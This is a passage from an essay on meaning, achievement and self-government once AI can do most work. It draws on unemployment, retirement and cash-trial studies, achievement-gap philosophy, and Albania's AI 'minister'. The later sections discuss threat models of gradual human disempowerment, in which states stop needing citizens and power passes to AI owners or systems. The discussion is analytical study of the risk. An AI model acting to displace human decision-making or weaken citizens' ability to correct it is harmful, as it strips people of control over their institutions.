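The largest recent American trial of cash payments has the same limitation. OpenResearch, a research organisation that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, ending in 2023. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that the payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second. Recipients could not live on $1,000 a month and knew that the payments would end, so few had reason to build a life without work.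 The trial shows that most people keep working when they get some money, perhaps because they like to work or because they still need to.

Retired people usually have a pension, nobody thinks less of them for not working, and they may have twenty years ahead of them. They report less purpose in life than people who still work, but retirement may not be the cause, since illness or bereavement can both take away a person's sense of purpose and lead her to retire. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans tried to separate the effect of retirement from such causes. They followed 8,113 Americans between 2006 and 2016 and measured purpose with seven statements, such as "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me".

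The method relies on the ages at which Americans can claim a public pension, which are 62 for a first claim and between 65 and 67 for a full pension. A person's sense of purpose doesn't affect when she turns 62, but turning 62 made people 17 percentage points more likely to have retired. If purpose also rises above its general trend at that age, retirement is the likely cause. In a simplified case with only the first threshold, average purpose might rise by 0.054 standard deviations. Dividing that by 0.17 would give an average effect of about 0.32 standard deviations for people who retired because they had turned 62.

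In the plain comparison, retired people looked 0.21 standard deviations worse off, but this method estimated that retirement made people 0.32 standard deviations better off, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. The margin of error is wide, from 0.07 to 0.57. For people who had been retired for four to eight years, the estimated improvement was 0.20, which could be chance, so the improvement may not last.

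The result applies only to people who retired *because* they reached a pension age. A surgeon who loves her work and continues until 75 does not affect the estimate. People who retired for this reason at 62 were 44 percent less likely than the full sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 48 percent less likely to have had above-median earnings. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that poorer people leaving bad jobs account for the gain. This is reasonable, but they did not measure the effect separately for people leaving good jobs.

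### Why the results seem to conflict

When people stop working, their income, status and daily structure may all change at once. Whether they chose to stop also matters. The studies differ in all four respects.

| Group | Income | Status | Daily structure | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal villagers | Fell sharply | Fell | Lost | None | Apathy and resignation |
| Refugees given a job rather than equal cash | The same | Rose within the family, mainly for men | Slightly more | Idleness was forced on them, but they took the job freely | Much better mental health |
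| Britons starting 1–8 hours' work | Household income held constant | Probably rose | Slightly more | Mixed | Better mental health for most groups |
| Swedish lottery winners | Rose | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Free to stop, but few did | Slightly higher life satisfaction |
| OpenResearch recipients | Rose for three years | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Free to cut their hours | Less stress for about a year |
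| American retirees | Usually fell, with a pension | From worker to pensioner | Lost | Mostly their own | More purpose, at least at first |

Income explains part of the misery in Marienthal, but it can't explain the results of the refugee experiment, in which both groups received the same amount. Daily structure looks less important than Jahoda thought. Retired people lose as much of it as unemployed people do and seem to cope, and the refugees' calendars made no difference. Retired people may make their own routines, which is easier with a pension and good health.

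The evidence for status is stronger. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from long unemployment into retirement. Their days changed little, since they weren't working before or after, but their life satisfaction rose markedly. People who retired from jobs showed no such rise. The most natural explanation is that once the unemployed people retired, society no longer expected them to work.

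Whether people chose to stop working also matters. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found, again in Germany, that people who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before, while those forced out were less satisfied. But being forced out often means losing income and status too, so the effect of choice is hard to isolate.

The researchers also measured different things. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe et al., 2010) reported that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than employed ones but felt about as good over a day, because they spent more of it on things they enjoyed. Measuring only mood would have shown little harm from unemployment. None of these studies measured whether people's lives had meaning, as distinct from whether they felt meaningful.

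### Workers affected by AI

There is still little research on how people live after losing a job to AI. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), by Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, comes fairly close to the subject. It followed German workers from 2000 to 2020. Workers in occupations exposed to AI did not, on the whole, have worse mental health, and their physical health improved slightly. Using workers' own reports of exposure, the study found small declines in life and job satisfaction. But the data end before chatbots became common, and the workers studied still had jobs.

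Even a good study of people displaced by AI would have the same problem as the Marienthal study. Most of them would also have lost their wages, so it would be hard to separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. The mathematicians of 2026 are in some ways a better test because most of them kept their positions, and many still grieved. Their testimony suggests that losing a role can hurt even without any loss of pay or formal status, at least for people who are unusually attached to their work.

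O'Neill and colleagues cite retirement as a reason for reassurance about AI. They argue that people whose identity no longer depends on a job turn to community, care, learning, nature and civic life. The retirement studies partly support this, but while retired people do these things, other people still work to keep society running.

### From a minority to a whole society

Several differences make the unemployment studies too pessimistic as a guide to an automated society. The argument assumes everyone would have enough money, which the Marienthal villagers did not, and that nobody would lose their income for doing odd jobs. Free time is also worth more when friends have it too. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim, in *Time as a Network Good* (2014), found that unemployed Americans' well-being rises almost as much at weekends as employed Americans' does, presumably because other people are free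 then, as they could be every day if nobody had to work.

Stigma would probably fall as well. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data in 2003 that unemployment hurt people less, particularly men, when their partners or many others in their region were also unemployed. If nobody had a job, no man would rank himself lower in his family for failing to earn, so the refugee experiment may also exaggerate what people would lose. But in Marienthal most families were out of work together, which should have reduced the shame, and they still became apathetic. Poverty may explain this, or they may have kept judging themselves by the standards of a country where men were still expected to work.

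The studies of lottery winners and retirees are biased in the other direction. A lottery winner who gets bored can go back to work, and a retired teacher can often find a few hours' teaching. Both know they have the option even if they never use it. In a fully automated society, people could still do something similar to their old jobs, but nobody would need them to do it.

Retired people also go on being useful. They look after grandchildren while the parents work, drive neighbours to hospital and run charities that would otherwise close. If AI met all these needs, they might lose the chance to contribute. The sense of purpose that retired people report may also depend partly on work they have already done. A retired nurse can look back on forty years of patients, but people who had never been needed would have no such record. Retirement is therefore a weak test of premise 4, the claim that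 nothing else fully replaces what people would lose. It shows that many people can do without a job for some years, after a working life and while other people still need them.

The studies may be too short to show the long-term effects of not working. The refugee experiment lasted eight weeks, the cash trial three years, and most of the evidence on retirement covers less than a decade. People may need longer than that to build a good life without work, in which case the early results look worse than the eventual ones. But boredom could also take years to set in, which would make the early results look better. Everyone in these studies also grew up expecting to work, so the results can't show whether later generations would adjust, as Keynes's argument suggests, or would never acquire the discipline and skills that let their grandparents enjoy retirement.

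## Whether results produced with AI are still human achievements

A retired nurse can take pride in her patients' recoveries because she helped bring them about. If she had spent forty years watching a machine treat them, she would have less to be proud of, even if just as many got well. How much less depends on what makes a result someone's own achievement, a question philosophers largely neglected until the 2010s.

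### What makes a result an achievement

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) gives the most detailed account of what makes something an achievement. Bradford (2016) explains in *Featured Philosop-her* that an achievement is a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product. The product can be worthless in itself, like standing on top of Mount Everest, as long as getting there was hard. Someone who flies to the summit by helicopter ends up in the same place but has achieved hardly anything. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying his shoes can be an achievement for a man with one arm.

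The requirement of competence rules out people who have no real idea what they are doing, but it leaves room for luck, as in the discovery of penicillin. According to Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car*, Bradford's book says that a person causes an outcome competently to the extent that he has justified, true beliefs about how his actions cause it. The philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein objects that a person can have knowledge without competence, or the reverse, and gives the example of Ben, who knows everything about cars and the rules of the road but has never been in a car. *How to Drive a Car* replies that Bradford never claimed such beliefs were enough for an achievement. Mathematicians who read machine proofs could end up in Ben's position, able to follow every line of a proof but not to find one like it.

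Bradford thinks achievements are good for people because they exercise reason and the will, which she considers characteristic human capacities. In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Sukaina Hirji argues that this approach focuses too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement can fully exercise other capacities, such as creativity. A program that spares a researcher a month of tedious calculation takes away part of her achievement if effort is what counts, but she loses little if creativity can count as much. She would then lose a great deal to a program that produced the ideas and left her the calculations.

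John Danaher, the critic of work discussed earlier, and his fellow philosopher Sven Nyholm adapt Bradford's account to the workplace. They judge an achievement by four conditions:

1. the value of what the person produces
2. the person's causal contribution, which must be significant and not just lucky
3. what it cost the person in effort, time, attention or stress
4. whether the person acted voluntarily

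These are matters of degree, and Danaher and Nyholm weigh them together. Someone who finishes a marathon because a gunman forced her to run has still achieved something. A professional runner finds the race easier than a beginner does but has put in years of training. Making a task harder for no reason, though, doesn't make completing it a greater achievement.

### How automation could open achievement gaps

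Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens three of the four conditions, even for workers who keep their jobs. It can reduce the value of what each worker produces. They compare people who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary for the concert but don't make the music that gives it its value. Workers who follow a machine's instructions, such as warehouse staff whose routes an algorithm plans, lose the chance to use their own judgment.

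Automation also breaks the causal connection between workers and results. When a robot assembles cars, the people who used to assemble them no longer have a part in making them. Supervisors keep more of the connection, but there are few such jobs, and even supervisors can lose it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not work out its winning moves, some of which surprised them.

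Work demands less of workers because companies usually buy machines to save effort. An Uber driver may have to work longer hours to earn a decent wage, but Danaher and Nyholm doubt that extra hours of less valuable work make up for the loss. They put little weight on whether work is voluntary, because something a person did unwillingly can still be an achievement.

If the conditions fail badly enough, the outcome is an achievement gap, a valuable result for which no person can claim credit because machines did the part that would have earned it. Danaher and Nyholm call this the reverse of the responsibility gap, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. A self-driving car might learn to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could foresee or control. If it then killed someone, blaming either would seem unfair, because people deserve blame only for what they could know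 about and control. Similarly, if an AI system found a new drug in an equally opaque way, nobody could be praised for the discovery.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), citing Porsdam Mann and colleagues, warns that people who use AI may end up "losing on both sides": they take full responsibility for mistakes, because they usually decide whether to publish, but the public gives the system part of the credit for whatever is good. This is partly justified. A scientist who publishes a machine's result without checking it is at fault for not checking if the result is false, but has done nothing to earn praise if it is true.

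The paper proposes that authorship should belong to a person who can defend the work, respond to challenges and retract it if necessary. That would make clear who is responsible, but it would not show that the author had achieved anything, because a person can learn to defend a proof that she did nothing to find.

### One theorem proved in four ways

Suppose a mathematician freely chooses to work on a conjecture and ends up with a correct proof. How she gets there doesn't affect the theorem's value or the freedom of her choice, but it does affect her causal contribution and the effort and sacrifice required of her.

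| How she gets the proof | Value of the theorem | Her causal contribution | Cost to her | Voluntary | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | High | All of it | Two years' work | Yes | Full |
| An AI checks her steps | High | Nearly all of it | Slightly less | Yes | Full, or very nearly |
| An AI finds the key idea | High | Everything except the decisive step | Still close to two years' work | Yes | For her own parts, but not for solving the problem |
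| She types one request | High | Choosing the question | A few minutes | Yes | At most for the question |

An AI that checks a mathematician's proof does the job of a careful colleague. If it finds a gap and she repairs it, the proof is still her achievement.

A mathematician cannot be credited with solving a problem when the AI finds the key idea, and the first condition she fails to meet is causal contribution. She may have spent two years reducing the conjecture to a single lemma (a smaller statement that the proof needs) before the AI proved it, but her effort did not overcome the obstacle. On Bradford's account, the process is still difficult, but the mathematician did not competently produce the part of the proof that made the problem hard.

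The mathematician doesn't regain credit for the lemma by checking it afterwards. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which proposes rules for reporting the use of AI in information theory, states that human verification does not change where an argument came from. It also advises against labelling such a theorem simply "human-proved" or "AI-proved", because later researchers need to know who or what supplied the main ideas. The mathematician keeps credit for her reduction, which could be the greater part of the achievement if the lemma turned out to be routine. When an AI writes nearly all of a proof but depends on a person's crucial reduction, the person has the better claim to credit.

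When she types one request, her part also mostly stops being difficult. She is competent only in the limited sense that she knows the system will probably return a proof. She may deserve credit for asking a good question. The company's engineers deserve credit for building the system, but that doesn't make the theorem theirs, just as a teacher can't claim everything her students later prove. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis falls somewhere between the last two rows, because he spent weeks steering Claude towards an approach.

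*When Does AI Threaten the Meaning of Human Activities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a test of how much of a result is a person's own. An interviewer imagines hiding the work as soon as it is finished and asking the person to explain the choices that went into it. A mathematician could answer in detail if she had worked alone or with a checker, but not if she had typed one request. If the AI had found the key idea, she could explain everything else, and she might also be able to explain the idea if the AI had taught it to her. The test is therefore better at showing whether she took part than who had the idea. The post also says that people who edit an AI's first draft have not really made its choices, because they are responding to what they see. That seems too strict for an editor who replaces most of the draft.

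### Two replies

In a 2021 reply to Danaher and Nyholm in *AI and Ethics*, Daniel Tigard agrees that automation threatens achievement but argues that the comparison with responsibility gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. He treats praise and blame as ways of responding to people, and achievements, like acts of kindness, as things that people respond to. He concludes that a lack of achievement, like a lack of kindness, is not a gap in responsibility.

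Tigard adds that a responsibility gap exists only when it seems fitting to hold someone responsible but there is nobody whom it is fitting to hold responsible. He imagines receiving a birthday greeting from a long-lost friend and feeling grateful, then learning that the friend's calendar sent it automatically. He has nobody to thank, but he also stops thinking that thanks are due. He thinks people who learn that a machine did the work will likewise stop feeling that anyone deserves praise for it.

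This is a good objection to the comparison. The two gaps also hurt different people, since a death for which nobody is to blame hurts the bereaved, whereas a missing achievement hurts the worker who could have had it. Tigard goes further and suggests that such workers can't be harmed in this way, because praising them for the result isn't fitting. That doesn't follow, because a child who is never taught to read deserves no praise for reading but has still lost something. Tigard himself accepts that missed opportunities for achievement are a problem that calls for a response, and the worry about AI depends only on them.

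In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Lucas Scripter (2024) separates the weak claim that some achievement gaps will appear from the strong claim that work will offer fewer achievements on balance. He accepts the weak claim. The strong claim also depends on automation removing more opportunities for achievement than it creates, which he thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not shown.

He describes two ways automation could create opportunities. In an "achievement spread", a machine takes over a subordinate task, which helps less skilled people reach a more important goal. A rural doctor with a diagnostic program may save a patient she would otherwise have lost. In an "achievement swap", the machine frees people for other demanding work. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had spared his profession much hard calculation and left more time for designing models, which was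 also difficult but more enjoyable. Cash machines similarly gave bank tellers more time to advise customers.

Scripter considers the objection that the rural doctor isn't achieving much because the program has made her job easy. He imagines a miracle healer who cures any illness with a touch of her finger, and then a company that sells everyone the same power. Neither the healer nor the customers achieve anything, however many lives they save. But he thinks a real doctor differs from them because she still has to do many difficult things besides diagnosis.

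This is convincing as long as the other tasks are still hard and people still do them. Scripter limits the claim to the near and middle term. In the world the numbered argument describes, AI also chooses the treatment, operates and explains the options to the patient better than a doctor could, so the doctor has no important task left to switch to. Scripter's argument therefore gives more reassurance about the next few years than about full automation. He leaves the overall balance of gains and losses to evidence rather than philosophy.

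Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe what warehouse workers lose. Choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and workers who follow a scanner at high speed may find the job harder than before. They have lost control over their movements, which he calls an "autonomy gap". The distinction matters because an employer who thought the problem was a lack of achievement might offer awards to the best performers and leave the scanners and surveillance in place.

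### Discoverers who could have been replaced

*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent while it wrote scientific software. The agent did most of the work, but the physicist redesigned the architecture, rejected a faulty fix and identified a correct formula. The paper argues that credit should reflect "irreplaceability, not volume", and that no agent in the study could have made these three decisions. The decisions do seem to deserve most of the credit. But if a better agent could find the same formula a year later, the physicist would become replaceable, and it would be strange for that to reduce the credit for work already done.

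The history of science also suggests that a person doesn't have to be irreplaceable to get credit for a discovery. Isaac Newton worked out calculus in the 1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz found it independently in the 1670s and published first, in 1684. Either man would have given mathematics calculus without the other, yet historians credit both.

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery independently in 179 of these cases, and three people in 51. Lord Kelvin alone made at least 32 discoveries that others also made. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that somebody else was about to make many of the discoveries that appear to be single.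 If he was right, most discoverers were replaceable, because someone else would have made the same discovery within a few years.

Bradford's conditions explain why Newton and Leibniz both still deserve credit for calculus. The conditions concern what a person actually did, and Leibniz competently did something very difficult, whatever was in Newton's unpublished papers. Like the case of Darwin and Wallace, their case counts against the strict reading of premise 3, that only an indispensable person makes a difference.

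In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) argues that being first to discover something doesn't matter in itself. He imagines learning that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because Fleming relieved enormous suffering on Earth and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the discoverer's joy and understanding.

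This is reassuring about rivals who keep their discoveries to themselves, but an AI system that found penicillin would make the drug available to others. If everyone already had it, Fleming could still enjoy rediscovering it and would still understand it, but he would save nobody. Lederman recognises the problem. He thinks meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that losing all such work would be a real loss, though not one that would make life worse overall.

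An always-available machine may differ from a human rival in kind or only in degree, depending on what a mathematician hoped to gain from her work. If she wanted an achievement, the difference is one of degree at most. A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, and climbing the mountain is still an achievement. Bradford also points out that people bake their own bread when they could easily get better bread, which suggests that they value doing something difficult for its own sake. A mathematician who refuses to ask the machine because she wants to find the proof herself doesn't break Danaher and Nyholm's rule against arbitrary difficulty, since her refusal isn't arbitrary.

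For a discoverer who wanted to contribute, being replaceable by a machine can differ in kind from being replaceable by another person. A discoverer whom other people could replace still adds something, because when she solves one problem, her rivals are free to work on another. Merton's evidence shows that particular discoveries seldom depended on one person, but not that science would have advanced just as far with half as many scientists. Once machines can work on every problem at almost no cost, a person who solves one no longer frees anyone to work on another. And if Newton had replaced Leibniz, a person would still have discovered calculus, whereas a machine could replace every human discoverer at once.

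A machine that is always available also forces people to choose between achieving something themselves and being useful. A climber can refuse the helicopter without harming anyone, but a cancer researcher who refused to use AI because she wanted to find the cure herself would be making patients wait. Leibniz did not face that choice, because he had no quicker way to get the calculus and harmed nobody by working it out himself.

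## Self-government when machines decide better

A citizen has a share in governing, but she can't claim a law as her own achievement in the way Leibniz could claim the calculus, because millions of others had as much to do with it. Her share includes influence over public decisions and standing as someone who takes part in making them, and AI could take away both. People can have either without the other. A dictator who studies opinion polls and does whatever the majority wants gives his subjects influence but no standing. A conservative who has spent her life in a safe socialist district has never affected who represents her, but she votes on the same terms as everybody else.

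### Why governments have needed their people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. In its account, states and markets serve people as well as they do partly because of elections and consumer choice, and partly because institutions have needed people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a population that mostly cooperates. A government that treats its people badly enough faces strikes, tax evasion and officials who ignore orders, so even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

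AI could gradually end the state's dependence on most of its citizens. Companies replace workers because machines are cheaper, and a firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses business to firms that don't. As labour's share of income shrinks, the state comes to rely on taxing the owners of AI rather than workers. Software then replaces clerks, police officers and eventually soldiers. By that point the state can raise money, carry out its decisions and put down protests without help from most of its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, if each company and ministry simply chooses the tool that works better.

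Changes in the economy, culture and the state also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favor automated business. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, they affect what people consider normal, including whether people still think humans should make the important decisions. A government that depends on AI for revenue and advice has little reason to restrict it, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could permanently lose the ability to change course.

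History partly supports the claim that rulers respond to need. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) points out that the industrial revolution brought the threat of socialist revolutions, and that all the advanced economies built welfare states to prevent them. He also notes that the samurai lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. He fears that elites who no longer depended on a large population for production or military power would want to undo reforms such as public education, and would have no incentive to fund a basic income. He presents this as a catastrophic possibility, not a forecast. Still, it challenges the numbered argument's assumption that everyone has enough, because people who can't enforce their payments depend on the goodwill of whoever makes them.

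Oil-rich countries are a closer test, since their governments can also fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that growing oil income made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can evidently survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. But no government has yet been as independent of its citizens as a fully automated one would be, because even oil states need human soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders.

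### Who would still have power

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that if AI does what it is told, the people who give it instructions keep their power. The post accepts that most citizens could lose influence once states no longer need their labour, but describes this as power concentrating among a few owners, executives and officials. It argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would probably keep control, since they could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose it. The post's guess is that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

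One reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British ministers govern in the name of a king who decides almost nothing, and a president who approved a thousand AI-drafted orders a day might decide little more. The comparison is imperfect because English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought and lost a civil war over it. A president with an honest adviser would probably notice too, but competition with other countries might still push him to keep signing.

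The post also argues that humans would keep economic power, though it would be concentrated in a small fraction of them. These people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings and give the money to people. But people would depend on the state to protect their shares and distribute the tax revenue. A shareholder whom the government no longer needs has less bargaining power if it decides to take her shares.

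It would make little difference to most people whether power had passed to machines or to fifty people. The objection shows who would keep their agency, but it gives most people no reason to expect to be among them.

Other critics think people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, and thinks anticipation of very powerful AI might disrupt society before the technology itself does. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability for AI agents, observes that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies are political.

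Both are right that nothing about the process is inevitable, but people can resist partly because others need their work. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. A general strike and civil servants' refusal to carry out his orders brought him down within days. If obedient software had run the railways, power stations and ministries, he would have had much less to fear from a strike. Resistance is therefore more likely to work while institutions still depend on people, but people may not see the need for it in time. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 percent expected it to affect their own jobs.

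*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. It describes people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI governed in everyone's interest, losing influence might be worth it. Whether people would lose anything besides influence depends on how much taking part in government matters in itself.

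### Being right and being in charge

John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that algocracy, in which computer algorithms structure or make public decisions, threatens the legitimacy of those decisions even when they are good. He holds that a legitimate procedure must be open to human participation and understanding, and complex algorithms can restrict both.

Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of some decisions, but they would then make mistakes that the algorithms would have avoided. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by having people review the results, but reviewers who can't follow the reasoning add very little. Danaher concludes that neither response is likely to succeed without sacrificing other things people value. AI that explains itself well would weaken only half of his argument. A citizen could ask why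 it had recommended a tax and understand the answer, but she would still have had no part in choosing the tax.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of rule by those who know best. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. A doctor may be right that a patient needs an operation, but she can't operate without the patient's consent. Estlund thinks political authority has to be justifiable to every reasonable citizen, and reasonable citizens can disagree about who the experts are.

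AI might reduce that disagreement. Citizens distrust human experts partly because experts have their own backgrounds and interests, whereas an AI system could build up a long public record of predictions about unemployment or crime. After thirty years of accurate predictions, it might be unreasonable to deny that the system was the best guide to reducing burglary. But no record of predictions could establish how much privacy people should give up for fewer burglaries, because no later event would prove the answer right. Estlund's point is therefore most persuasive for choices about ends, but many public decisions involve both ends and means. The right speed limit, for instance, depends on how many deaths it would prevent and on how much people's time is worth.

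Heidari and Mohseni remark that a correct forecast of an election would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer called Multivac works out who has won a presidential election after questioning a single voter. Everyone else still has a kind of influence, because Multivac takes their likely opinions into account, but they no longer do anything to exercise it.

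An accurate forecast of a vote has to predict what people would think after a campaign in which they heard new arguments. If the government cancelled the campaign along with the vote, many citizens would never form those opinions. The government would be acting on views that people would have held, and the losing side would never have had a chance to change anyone's mind. Someone who cares only about results could still call the vote an unnecessary expense.

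Not every decision needs a vote. Heidari and Mohseni point out that full deliberation is demanding and that legislatures already reserve it for important decisions. They would let AI collect people's preferences, propose priorities and handle many routine choices. But people would have to set the standards for judging the AI's proposals, have reasons they can state for endorsing the ones they adopt, and keep real authority to reject the rest.

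### The kindly master and the mild power

Philosophers in the republican tradition think that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on his master staying kind. By the same reasoning, an AI government that never made a bad decision would still leave people unfree if they had no control over it.

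The master is harder to identify when AI makes the decisions. A traffic light directs thousands of drivers a day without dominating them, because it has no will to impose. Obedient AI would be more capable but similar in this respect, so any domination would come from the people who could change its instructions. If citizens controlled those instructions together, AI could make many decisions for them without subjecting them to a master. Republicanism therefore allows more delegation than the image of the kindly master suggests, but only if citizens share control of the system.

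In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville worried about a vast, mild power that would look after citizens' security and pleasures and spare them the trouble of thinking. It would act like a parent who kept their children from growing up. Citizens might still elect their rulers, returning to dependence after each vote, but Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up managing their own affairs would choose well.

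Tocqueville's warning applies even where Pettit's condition seems to hold, because citizens could keep formal control over AI and rarely use it. He was thinking of human officials, who were too few and too slow to manage everything, but AI could fill in a citizen's tax return, pick her children's school and tell her which candidate best matched her views in an afternoon. He valued juries and town meetings because they made ordinary people deal with public business. A government that cared only about accuracy would replace both with machines if the machines did better.

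Some people find public business tedious and would gladly hand it over to machines. That preference is reasonable, and many citizens of democracies already act on it by not voting. But a person who doesn't vote gives up only her own say, and she can change her mind at the next election. A society that hands over its decisions also takes a say away from people who wanted to keep theirs, and from children who were never consulted.

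### One vote in 60 million

The best objection to this is that an ordinary citizen has almost no influence to lose. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need that state to win by the chance that its vote would then be tied. The average voter's chance was about 1 in 60 million, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote counted most, such as New Mexico and Virginia. At the average rate, someone who votes in sixteen presidential elections has roughly a 1 in 4 million chance of ever deciding one.

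A vote can still have considerable expected value, because a decisive vote would affect everybody. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $200 better off, or $60 billion in total. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $1,000 to the country. Now suppose AI drafts all the policies and both candidates would approve nearly everything it proposed, so the difference between them falls to $2 a person. With the same chance of deciding the election, the vote is worth only $10. AI could therefore remove most of a vote's expected value without changing the electoral system.

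People would mostly lose collective influence. An electorate decides who governs, even though hardly any voter ever decides it alone. On the looser reading of premise 3, each voter makes a difference by contributing to the result. If elections no longer affected policy, or no longer took place, citizens would have no joint decision to contribute to. The objection shows that voters would be mistaken to mourn a personal power they never had, but not that the electorate had no power.

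The power to reverse decisions may matter even more than the power to make them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, other systems to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They call disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a country that had let AI run its hospitals for fifty years but could still take them back would have kept an important kind of control.

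People can lose that control while keeping the legal right to it. Permission to switch off the software that runs an electricity grid is of little use if nobody can run the grid without it. Citizens also need to recognise when something has gone wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated method to demand repayments from people on welfare, and after several years the government agreed in 2020 to refund about 470,000 wrongly calculated debts. Lawyers and journalists could explain the central mistake of treating a year's income as if people had earned it evenly. Citizens would find it much harder to challenge a system that usually made better decisions than they did, because most of their complaints would be mistaken and officials would get used to dismissing them.

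A person's standing as a citizen doesn't depend on their chance of casting a decisive vote. Switzerland kept women from voting in federal elections until 1971. Hardly any Swiss woman lost a realistic chance to decide an election, but all of them could object that men were treating them as people to be governed rather than as fellow citizens. Part of the insult was that men could vote and women couldn't, and that part would disappear if machines governed everyone alike. But everyone would then live as Swiss women had, under laws that others had made for them. They would be moral patients in public life, however well the machines looked after them.

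### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving AI the appearance of public office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, an AI system, as a cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). He promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The country's information agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026).

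Diella's legal status was unclear from the start. *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (Value the Markets) reports that analysts believed Rama had authority over Diella's creation and functioning, and that the president stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the avatar answered in a speech to parliament that the constitution does not speak "of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". That doesn't settle who would be responsible for a bad decision. A human minister can refuse an improper order or resign in protest, but a prime minister who controls a digital one faces neither risk. In Pettit's terms, any arbitrary power would belong to Rama.

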